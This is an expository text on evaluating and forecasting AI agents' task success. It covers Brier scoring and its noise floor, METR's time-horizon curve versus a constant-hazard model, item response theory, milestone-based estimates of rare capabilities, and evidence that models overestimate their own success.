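An evaluator can score a forecast by its squared error against each run, averaged over the runs, or by its squared error against the pass rate. Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and the agent passes seven runs out of ten. The first method gives 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, and the second gives (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The two scores always differ by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the pass rate, so the difference here is 0.21 whatever the forecast. The choice of method therefore doesn't change which forecaster does better on these tasks, but it can make the same forecaster look mediocre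 or excellent.

More runs do not lower the floor if the evaluator scores each outcome separately. Suvarna and colleagues did this with 32 attempts per task, which made their averages more precise but left the floor at p(1 − p).

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, scored forecasts against pass rates and calculated the floor. They trained language models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to answer correctly with the information they had. For each question and set of information, they sampled ten answers. Since p is unknown, they estimated the floor by averaging

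p̂(1 − p̂) / (K − 1)

over the test set. They divide by K − 1 rather than K because p̂(1 − p̂) is on average a little smaller than p(1 − p). With a single run it is always zero. A question answered correctly seven times out of ten contributes 0.21/9 ≈ 0.023.

The table gives the results, averaged over four models. The last column is the square root of the difference between the Brier score and the floor.

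| Test set | Noise floor | Brier score | Typical error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions (MIMIC) | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.30 |
| Medical exam cases (MedQA) | 0.008 | 0.111 | 0.32 |
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.30 |

The scores are more than 13 times the floor, so Li and colleagues conclude that ten answers are enough to compare forecasting methods. The last column shows that even after training, the forecasts still typically missed the true success probability by about 30 percentage points. These Brier scores of about 0.1 can't be compared directly with GLM-5.2's 0.21, because the two papers score forecasts against different things.

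The floor also limits the skill score. Against single outcomes, the baseline P(1 − P) is the floor plus Var(pᵢ), the variance between tasks. The highest skill score anyone can expect on a large task set is therefore about

Var(pᵢ) / (P(1 − P))

This is 0 for agent A, which passes every task half the time, and 1 for agent B, which always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. In the earlier example based on GPT-5, where the success probability is 1 for a third of the tasks, 0 for another third and 0.5 for the rest, it is 0.167/0.25 ≈ 0.67. A skill score of 0.5 would be a good result for the agent in that example but an unremarkable one for agent B.

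If the evaluator scores forecasts against pass rates, she must calculate the baseline against pass rates too. A constant forecast of P then scores the variance of the observed pass rates, which is less than P(1 − P) unless the agent gets the same result on every attempt at a given task. Using P(1 − P) as the baseline would therefore give even a constant forecast a positive skill score.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

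Like a pass rate, the average Brier score is a mean over a sample of tasks, so it has a standard error. In the ten-task example, the standard deviation of the individual scores is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.29/√10 ≈ 0.092, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.40. The forecaster's lead of 0.02 over the constant forecast is much smaller than the standard error.

An average forecast score needs clustered error bars when the task set includes repeated runs or task families, just as a pass rate does, because a forecaster who misjudges one task in a family will probably misjudge the others. Suvarna and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole tasks 1,000 times, which kept each task's results together.

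To compare two forecasters, the evaluator should have both forecast the same tasks and calculate the difference in their scores on each task. Suppose an agent's success probability is 0.7 on every task, and one forecaster always says 0.7 and the other 0.6. The accurate forecaster's expected score is lower by 0.01. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009 if both forecast the same tasks and about 0.02 if each forecasts a different 100. For the 0.01 difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs about 340 shared tasks or about 1,700 separate tasks for each forecaster.

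Pairing helps here because both forecasters lose points when the agent unexpectedly fails. It helps less when their forecasts differ a lot. In the ten-task example, the paired difference between the forecaster and the constant forecast of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.10, slightly larger than the standard error of her score alone.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An average score also depends on the mix of tasks, and forecasts that look well calibrated on one mix can be badly wrong on another. In the running example of clean and fuzzy tasks, 90% of the task set is clean, compared with 60% of the population, so the agent's expected pass rate is 75% on the task set and 60% in the population.

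Suppose a forecaster ignores the difference and says 0.75 for every task. On the task set she is perfectly calibrated, since the agent passes 75% of the tasks she forecasts at 0.75. But the agent passes 80% of clean tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones, so her forecasts are 5 points too low on the former and 45 points too high on the latter. The two errors cancel only because the task set contains nine times as many clean tasks. The table compares her expected Brier scores with those of a forecaster who says 0.8 for clean tasks and 0.3 for fuzzy ones:

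| Tasks | Always 0.75 | 0.8 for clean, 0.3 for fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1625 | 0.16 |
| Fuzzy | 0.4125 | 0.21 |
| Task set (90% clean) | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Population (60% clean) | 0.2625 | 0.18 |

In the population, the constant forecasts are 15 points too high on average. They score worse than a constant forecast of 0.60, which would get 0.24. The better forecaster's lead grows from 0.0225 on the task set to 0.0825 in the population, so a company that compared the two forecasters by their task set scores would underestimate how much the choice matters.

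The evaluator can estimate the population scores from the task set by weighting each task's Brier score, as she would weight its pass or fail result. The weighting reduces precision here too. With 90 clean and 10 fuzzy tasks, the weighted estimate of the difference between the forecasters has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly all of it from the fuzzy tasks.

Weighting corrects the estimate of the score but does not improve the forecasts. If the forecaster forecasts 0.75 for every task, the manager will still delegate fuzzy tasks that the agent usually fails. Forecasts calibrated separately for clean and fuzzy tasks stay calibrated under any mix of the two, as long as the success rate within each kind stays the same.

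Li and colleagues tested an extreme case in which all the tasks are of a new kind. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to forecast its own success on medical exam cases, where it was right about half the time. They then tested it on hospital admissions, where it was right 81% of the time. Its AUC, which measures only how well the forecasts rank the tasks, rose from 0.689 before training to 0.746. But its Brier score got worse, from 0.124 to 0.167, because its forecasts still reflected its lower success rate on the exam cases. Training on hospital admissions brought the Brier score down to 0.098.

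The two datasets differ in task as well as difficulty, since the model must name a diagnosis in the exam cases but choose one of four diseases in the hospital cases. In the other direction, training on hospital admissions did improve the Brier score on exam cases, from 0.268 to 0.189. But the forecasts remained too confident, and training on exam cases lowered it to 0.107. In both directions, the model learned something general about which cases were easier, but not how often it would succeed on the new kind of task.

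An evaluator can look for hidden errors by checking calibration within each kind of task. Ten fuzzy tasks are enough to expose the 45-point error above, because an agent with a 75% chance on each would pass three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Detecting smaller errors takes many more tasks. She would need about 84 fuzzy tasks for a 10-point error to equal two standard errors.

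## Forecasting success from task difficulty and agent ability

A per-task forecast can beat an agent's overall pass rate only if the agent finds some tasks harder than others and the forecaster can tell which. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), researchers inferred the capabilities of artificial agents from their results, used those capabilities to forecast the result of each task, and compared the forecasts with each agent's pass rate by Brier score. The pass rate was the better forecast for an agent that had the same 0.9 probability of passing each task.

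Real agents are less uniform, so most forecasting methods combine a number for the task's difficulty with one for the agent's ability.

### METR's logistic curve

METR's curve uses human working time as its measure of difficulty and turns it into a success probability:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

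The value of the slope depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's code uses base 2, according to Jacob Hilton, who ran it for *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. The slopes he listed for 14 AI models range from 0.49 to 0.78 and average about 0.6. In base 2, a slope of 0.6 means that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), fall by a factor of e⁰·⁶ ≈ 1.8 each time the task length doubles. METR's published formula for calculating other horizons, such as the 80% horizon, assumes natural logarithms, which give the same curve a slope of 0.6/ln 2 ≈ 0.87.

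Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a task takes a person eight hours. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the curve gives a success probability of σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23. Someone who mistakenly used the slope of 0.6 with natural logarithms would get 0.30.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It also describes radioactive decay, and the time horizon becomes a half-life:

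p = 0.5^(t/h)

The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent has to complete all of them. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day of work has a 25% chance of completing two days of work.

For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two curves give these forecasts:

| Task length | Logistic (slope 0.6 per doubling) | Constant hazard |
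|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1 hour | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 hours | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 8 hours | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 16 hours | 0.14 | 0.004 |

The curves also differ when the work must be highly reliable. A manager who needs a 98% chance of success could delegate tasks of up to about 80 seconds under the logistic curve, and up to about three and a half minutes under the constant-hazard curve.

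Ord drew both curves over METR's original results and judged that they fit about equally well, with his own fitting some models better and others worse. He prefers the constant-hazard curve because it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two, but he left a formal comparison to later work. He also points out that a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, give a similar ratio of about 0.25. This is weak support for a constant hazard, because METR calculated both horizons from its fitted logistic curve.

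People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks of around 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another explanation is that the data mix people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the average success rate falls more slowly than a single hazard rate would predict, because the strongest people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

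The same averaging could happen with tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each of two kinds of task, and passes 80% of two-hour tasks of the first kind and 20% of the second. With equal numbers of both kinds, its average is 50% at two hours. At eight hours, it passes 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the first kind and 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2% of the second, an average of about 21%. That is close to the logistic curve's 23%, although neither kind follows the logistic curve. The 21% average would also be a poor forecast for any individual task in the mix.

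### Scoring the two forecasts

For the eight-hour task, the forecasts of 0.23 and 0.06 get these penalties:

| Forecast | Brier, agent fails | Brier, agent passes | Log score, agent fails | Log score, agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 1.46 |
| Constant hazard, 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 2.77 |

The constant-hazard forecast scores slightly better than the logistic forecast if the agent fails and much worse if it passes. The logistic forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true probability of passing is above about 0.15, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

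One result isn't enough to tell which curve is right. For the correct forecast's expected lead to equal two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 100 independent eight-hour tasks if the logistic forecast is correct, or about 33 if the constant-hazard forecast is correct. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and some belong to the same families.

The choice of curve can still change a decision. Suppose checking the agent's work is easy, so a failure loses a tenth as much value as a success gains. Delegating is then worthwhile if the success probability is above 0.09. A manager would give the agent the eight-hour task based on the logistic curve but not based on the constant-hazard curve.

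### The hardest step

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation of the logistic shape. Hilton argues that a longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. As a rough approximation, he treats the whole task as being as difficult as its hardest step.

In his model, the task draws one random number for each unit of its length, and the agent draws a quantity of numbers that represents its ability. The agent succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the success probability is

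p = h / (h + t)

This is a logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1 in natural logarithms, or 0.69 per doubling. For the eight-hour task it gives 2/(2 + 8) = 0.20. Like Ord's curve, it has only one adjustable number per agent.

The fitted slopes are mostly a little below 0.69. Hilton expects this because errors in the measured task lengths flatten the curve. The fits probably also contain a mistake that made METR's curves slightly too shallow until METR corrected it in March 2026.

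Each model leaves out something important. With a constant hazard, agents never recover from small errors, and in Hilton's model they can fail only at the hardest step. Replying to Hilton, Ord called his own curve a first approximation and said he expects a better one to beat it. Hilton thinks the data are too noisy to fit a model that combines both ideas.

### METR's test on unseen families

In March 2026, METR tested about a dozen ways of predicting success from task length. Some used a logistic curve with an extra restriction, such as a maximum success probability of 99.5%. Others used a different formula or averaged the results on tasks of similar length.

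For each model and each task family, METR fitted the curve without that model's runs on that family. It then predicted the model's success on each task in the family and scored the predictions against the actual results. It used squared error, as the Brier score does, and log likelihood, which is the log score with the sign reversed. When combining the scores across families, it gave a family of m tasks a weight of √m.

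METR left out whole families of tasks because tasks in the same family can be nearly identical. If it had left out one crossword puzzle and kept the others, a curve that closely fit the crossword results would have predicted the missing one well without being any better at predicting unfamiliar work. Flexible curves would have gained the most, since they can bend to fit a group of related tasks of similar length. A manager's next task usually isn't closely related to any in the test suite, so predicting results for a whole new family is more like the forecast she has to make.

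A logistic curve with a separate horizon for each model but one slope shared by all of them gave the best predictions on both scores. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions kept improving the further it moved them. The usual logistic curve, with a separate slope for each model, did about as well as several of the alternatives.

A model's own slope seems to be a noisy estimate. Language models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the log likelihood heavily penalises a curve that gives such tasks a 99.9% chance of success. The fitted curve therefore becomes shallower, which also changes its forecasts for long tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better.

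A shared slope limits this effect and makes the horizon less sensitive to errors in the task lengths. METR estimated the effect of these errors by adding artificial ones and extrapolating back to zero error. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with its own slope but by only 6% with the shared one. The two corrected horizons were close, at 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The result also weakens Ord's argument from simplicity. With a shared slope, the logistic curve has one adjustable number per model, as his does, plus one for the whole group. METR tested the Weibull curve, a more general version of Ord's constant-hazard curve in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task, and it did about as well as the usual logistic curve. METR did not test the constant-hazard curve, so the test does not establish whether it would have predicted better or worse.

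The shared slope may have had a slight advantage, because METR removed only one model's runs on a family at a time, so the other models' runs on that family could still influence the slope. This probably matters little, since one family has a small effect on a slope fitted to the whole suite.

A more serious limitation is that the unseen families come from the same suite as the rest, so the test can't detect errors that affect the whole suite.

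Forecasters also have to know how long the task would take a person. METR finds that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the logistic forecast on an eight-hour task is 0.23. It rises to 0.50 if the forecaster estimates the task at two hours, and falls to 0.08 if she estimates it at 32 hours. With errors of this size, a better estimate of the task's length may improve a forecast more than a better curve would.

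### Item response theory

Human time is only one way to measure difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the success probability is

p = σ(ability − difficulty)

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a task with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance of passing one with a difficulty of 2. The forecasts depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would not change any forecast.

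To fit the model, a researcher collects the results of many agents on many tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. A task that only the strongest agents pass gets a high difficulty. The agents do not all have to attempt the same tasks, because the model accounts for how hard each agent's tasks were.

METR's curve with a shared slope is a Rasch model in which human completion time sets each task's difficulty in advance. An agent's ability is β log h, where h is its time horizon, and a task's difficulty is β log t, where t is the time humans take to complete it. If each agent has its own slope, the model is no longer a Rasch model, because two agents' curves can cross, with one agent better at short tasks and the other at long ones.

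A common extension gives each task a discrimination parameter, a, so that p = σ(a(ability − difficulty)). When a is high, a small difference in ability has a large effect on the chance of success, and when a is zero, the task can't distinguish between agents.

A forecaster can't use the standard method for a task that no agent has attempted, because the task has no estimated difficulty. She has to predict the difficulty from something she can observe beforehand.

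### Predicting difficulty from task features

*Agent psychometrics* does this for coding tasks. The researchers first fit a Rasch model to existing results, which gives every attempted task a difficulty. They then fit a linear formula that predicts these difficulties from the tasks' features. For a new task, they use the formula to calculate its difficulty, subtract that from the agent's known ability and apply σ to the result.

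They used two kinds of features. One is a language model's ratings of each task on 15 questions, such as how easily someone could verify the solution and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The other is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The features were based on the task description, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution.

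An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and another for its scaffold. This makes it possible to forecast success for a combination of model and scaffold that nobody has tried. It also connects benchmarks, which often share models or scaffolds even when they have few complete agents in common.

The researchers hid part of the data in four ways. In the easiest setting, they hid individual results at random, so both the agent and the task appeared elsewhere in the data. In this setting, adding the two ability numbers worked almost as well as estimating a separate ability for each agent. In the other three settings, they hid new combinations of model and scaffold, new tasks from a familiar benchmark, or an entire benchmark.

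The table gives the AUC for these three settings. AUC measures how well forecasts rank passes above failures. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and in GSO, the agent must make programs run faster. The forecasts for new tasks and benchmarks use both ratings and embeddings.

| Hidden data | Benchmark | Baseline | Forecasts | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
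| New agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| New tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| New benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| New benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

For new tasks, the baseline forecast is the agent's average success rate on the other tasks. For a new benchmark, it is the language model's average success rate, whatever the scaffold. For new agents, it is the average success rate of other agents on the same task. The oracle is an item response model fitted to all the data, including the hidden results it is predicting, so its performance is an upper limit for this type of model.

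The forecasts beat the baseline in every case, but they are much closer to the oracle for new agents than for new tasks. Other agents' results on a task are apparently much better evidence of its difficulty than its description. When the whole benchmark was new, the ratings alone did better than ratings and embeddings together, scoring 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. The researchers recommend treating these forecasts as a coarse first estimate.

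The figures are hard to interpret for a manager who wants to sort tasks for a single agent. A baseline that gives an agent the same forecast for every new task would have an AUC of 0.5 for that agent. The baselines in the table are higher because the AUC also compares runs by different agents, and it is easy to predict that strong agents pass more often than weak ones. Part of the forecasts' AUC must also come from this difference between agents.

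A manager also has less information than a benchmark designer, who has the tests and a reference solution. When the language model rated SWE-bench Verified tasks from the description alone, the AUC was 0.786, compared with 0.845 when it had all the material. On GSO, the AUC from the description alone was 0.710, no better than the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material made almost no difference.

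AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. They can be systematically wrong on a new kind of task, as they were for Li and colleagues' medical cases. To use such forecasts to decide which tasks to delegate, an evaluator would need Brier or log scores on the new benchmark, or at least a comparison of the average forecast with the actual pass rate.

### Several abilities instead of one

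Giving each task a single difficulty number ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent. If one agent is good at mathematics and another at searching through documents, no single order is right for both.

ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gives each question a demand profile by having a language model rate it on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it requires. Each AI system has a matching ability profile. Its ability on each scale is the demand level at which its success rate falls to 50%, much like a time horizon.

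The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success on individual questions from the demand ratings. It predicted better than methods based on embeddings or on fine-tuning a language model, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is probably because the scales describe what a question requires, which carries over to other benchmarks better than patterns in its wording. But the questions came from existing benchmarks, and many are much shorter than the work people give to agents.

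### From results back to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how closely a task's difficulty for AI models matches the time humans take to complete it. They estimated difficulty by fitting an item response model to results from several benchmarks, including METR's original 170 tasks. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty, and difficulty accounted for 81% of its variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

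This relation lets researchers estimate human times from AI results, which is much cheaper than paying people to attempt the tasks. Liu and colleagues checked their estimates on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges with recorded times for the first human solution, and found that 92.3% were between half and twice the actual time. Two leading language models greatly overestimated the times when working from the task descriptions.

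The check left out every challenge that no model had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such tasks. These are probably the hardest challenges, so the method's accuracy on tasks beyond current models is unknown. Even on the remaining challenges, the estimates accounted for only 45% of the variation in human times.

BRIDGE can't produce a forecast for a task that no model has attempted, but its results affect how much forecasters can rely on METR's curve. Liu and colleagues found that success fell much more steeply with estimated human time on METR's tasks and SWE-bench than on GDPval and MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. If this holds generally, a slope fitted to METR's suite would give overconfident forecasts for office work, too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. But the difference may have other causes, such as the use of a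 language model to grade the GDPval tasks.

### Choosing informative tasks

Item response theory can also reduce the number of tasks an evaluator needs. Evaluators learn almost nothing about a strong agent's ability when it passes an easy task. In the Rasch model, the information from one run is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. This is greatest at p = 0.5, where a task is about five times as informative as at p = 0.95. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of the agent's ability after each result and picks a next task with a predicted success probability near 0.5.

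*Agent psychometrics* applies this to 30 new combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, where a full evaluation costs roughly $350 to $500. Before the first run, an estimate based on the known abilities of the model and scaffold was as accurate as one from about 10 randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the adaptive and random methods were about equally accurate.

In a larger study, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions. The questions fall into 163 groups, which they call tasks, such as questions about world religions. Their method scores each model on a general ability and three more specific ones, and at each step it chooses the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions.

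After 16 questions, the method predicted a model's average score on 112 groups it had not been tested on, with a mean error of less than 7 percentage points. By comparison, a pass rate from 16 random questions has a standard error of about 12 points when the true rate is 50%, and it describes only the group the questions came from. When the method also considered how many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) each question would use, it reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

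The 112 groups of questions were new to the model under test, but 55 other models had already answered those questions, so their difficulty was already known. A company would not have such a record for its own tasks. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, and their main results concern average scores, which can hide large errors on individual questions.

A set of tasks can be informative about an agent's ability without being representative of the work it will do. Suppose that three quarters of a company's tasks have a difficulty of −1 and the rest have a difficulty of 3. An evaluator tests an agent on tasks with a difficulty of 1. The agent passes half of them, so she estimates its ability as 1. The Rasch model then predicts a success rate of 88% on the company's easier tasks and 12% on the harder ones, or 69% overall. This prediction may be very accurate,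 even though the agent passed only 50% of the test tasks and none of them were like the company's.

But the estimate depends entirely on the model. If the company's harder tasks are also fuzzy, and the agent does worse on fuzzy tasks than the model predicts from their difficulty, she won't be able to tell from her results. A random sample of the company's tasks would include some fuzzy ones and give the right average without any theory of what makes tasks hard, but it would need many more tasks for the same precision. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by choosing informative tasks to estimate ability, then checking the forecasts on a small random sample of real work.

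### Multiplying the steps

All these methods work poorly when the probability of success is very low. If an agent has one chance in 400 of completing a dangerous task, 100 complete runs will probably all fail. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to address this by dividing such tasks into milestones. They ran the agent on each milestone from a prepared state in which the earlier ones were already complete, then multiplied the success rates to estimate the probability of completing the whole task.

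If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each will see about five successes per milestone. The product of the two observed rates estimates the 1/400 chance of completing the task, with about a tenth of the variance of an estimate from 100 complete runs. This calculation is a constant-hazard model with measured steps, and it shares that model's weakness of assuming that the agent must pass every step in order.

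Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested this method on ten small tasks by comparing its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs. The estimates were mostly accurate when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order as successes. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks, because agents skipped steps, guessed or found other routes. On the hardest task, the agent succeeded in 3% of complete runs, while the method estimated 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. In a safety evaluation, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a dangerous capability look rarer than it is.

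When an agent could not pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among several of its proposed next actions, then converted the amount of help into an estimated probability of success. Each step halved the estimate, even if the expert always picked the agent's first proposal. Ten trivial extra steps would divide it by about 1,000 without making the task harder. When Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a very easy task, the estimate was 0.4%, although the agent completed the task in 96% of runs.

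Milestone results also don't show how an agent would do if it could keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of the 2024 study's tasks, implementing a research paper. Google's Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of the task's four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial.

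Forty failures in forty runs are still compatible with a success probability of almost 9% at each milestone, since an agent with that probability would fail all forty about 2.5% of the time. The chance of eventually completing the task then depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If it has to start again each time, the forty failures support an upper limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, they support that limit for only 10 attempts.

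Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone runs do not test this assumption. Suppose a hidden condition, such as whether a server has a particular weakness, determines whether each attempt succeeds, and is favourable 5% of the time. Each of two milestones then has a 5% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, but the agent completes the whole task 5% of the time.

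## Forecasts made by the models themselves

A difficulty-based forecast needs a record of earlier results, which a company trying out a new kind of work may not have. The company can instead ask the model how likely it is to pass the task. This costs almost nothing, and the answer may reflect the model's own strengths and weaknesses, which a difficulty rating leaves out.

The best time to ask a model for a forecast depends on the decision it will inform. Before starting, the model has only the instructions, and its forecast can help a manager decide whether to delegate the task. During the run, it also has the files, the error messages and the results of its own commands, so a falling forecast can be a reason to stop the run or call in a person. After finishing, it can review the whole attempt, and its forecast can help the manager decide whether someone should check the result. Later forecasts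 draw on more information, so scores for forecasts made at different stages are not directly comparable.

### Before starting

Suvarna and colleagues, whose three models all scored worse than a constant forecast, gave each model the task's instructions and asked it to "estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully" as a single number between 0 and 1. The model could not look at files or run commands. Because a model's answer varies between calls, they asked five times per task and used the mean as the forecast. They counted attempts that crashed as failures.

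Averaging the five answers improves the score a little. Whatever the outcome, the average Brier score of the answers equals the Brier score of their mean plus their variance. If a model answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is 0.02, so the mean of 0.7 scores 0.02 better than the individual answers do on average. A manager who asks only once can therefore expect slightly worse forecasts than the published ones.

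The 100 tasks in the earlier comparison come from the TBLite benchmark. The table also includes Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder. The average forecasts are derived from the pass rates and each model's average overconfidence.

| Model | Average forecast, TBLite | Pass rate, TBLite | Average forecast, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Pass rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
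| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On the harder benchmark, each model's average forecast fell by almost as much as its pass rate did. The forecasts therefore reflect the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks, but they are much too high on both.

The models' forecasts reflect differences between models less well. Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, passes 13 percentage points more of the TBLite tasks, but its average forecast is 3 points lower. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 passed 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B passed none. Perhaps the models estimate how hard a task would be for a capable system in general. The Terminal-Bench result is weak evidence for this because it is a single task that the researchers picked as an illustration, but the TBLite averages point the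 same way.

The prompt also did not mention the scaffold, which affects the answer. Qwen3.5-9B passed 43% of the TBLite tasks in the scaffold used for the main experiments and 25% in another. Without this information, the model would give the same forecast for both scaffolds, and it could not be right for both. An evaluator can easily add such details to the prompt, though their absence would explain only a small part of the gap between 80% and 42%.

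Models' forecasts of their performance on a whole set of tasks seem no more reliable. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had four models predict facts from rows of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a flight will be late. They first described each dataset and the fact to predict, and asked the model to rate its skill on a scale or forecast its AUC. Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its actual AUC, while the three weaker models' answers had little or no relation to theirs.

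The researchers got a better signal by measuring how much the model's predictions varied from row to row, which requires no correct answers. This spread accounted for 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC across datasets and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest relation of any measure they tried. When models failed, they often gave nearly the same prediction for every row. The four models are now old, and the strongest also predicted its own performance best, so newer models may do better.

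Good results on similar work would not have been a safe substitute either. Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset.

### After finishing

A model has much more information to base a forecast on once a run has finished. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agent can usually test its work on some provided cases, but the evaluator scores it on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

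Each model made eight runs per task. For the 21 tasks where the researchers could score the provided and hidden cases by the same rule, each model then read the instructions and the log of each of its runs and forecast the hidden score, giving a median and an 80% interval. In the prompt, the researchers pointed out the difference between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk. This should have made the forecasts more cautious, if anything.

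All 14 models' forecasts were too high on average, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The mean excess was 21 points.

Asking for a median may account for some of this. About one in seven software runs passed every check on the provided cases but scored 0 on the hidden ones. If a run has a one-in-seven chance of scoring 0 and otherwise scores 60, its median score is 60 but its expected score is about 51. The intervals are harder to explain this way. The hidden score fell below the 80% interval in 44% of runs, compared with about 10% expected for a calibrated interval with equal tails.

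The 21-point overestimate has two sources. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower than on the provided cases, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. That gap accounts for about 12 of the 21 points. The remaining 9 or so come from overestimating the scores on the provided cases. The forecasts were worst on two tasks whose hidden cases came from new machines or new regions of the world. On those tasks, the models forecast average scores of 75 to 82, but the actual averages were 24 to 33.

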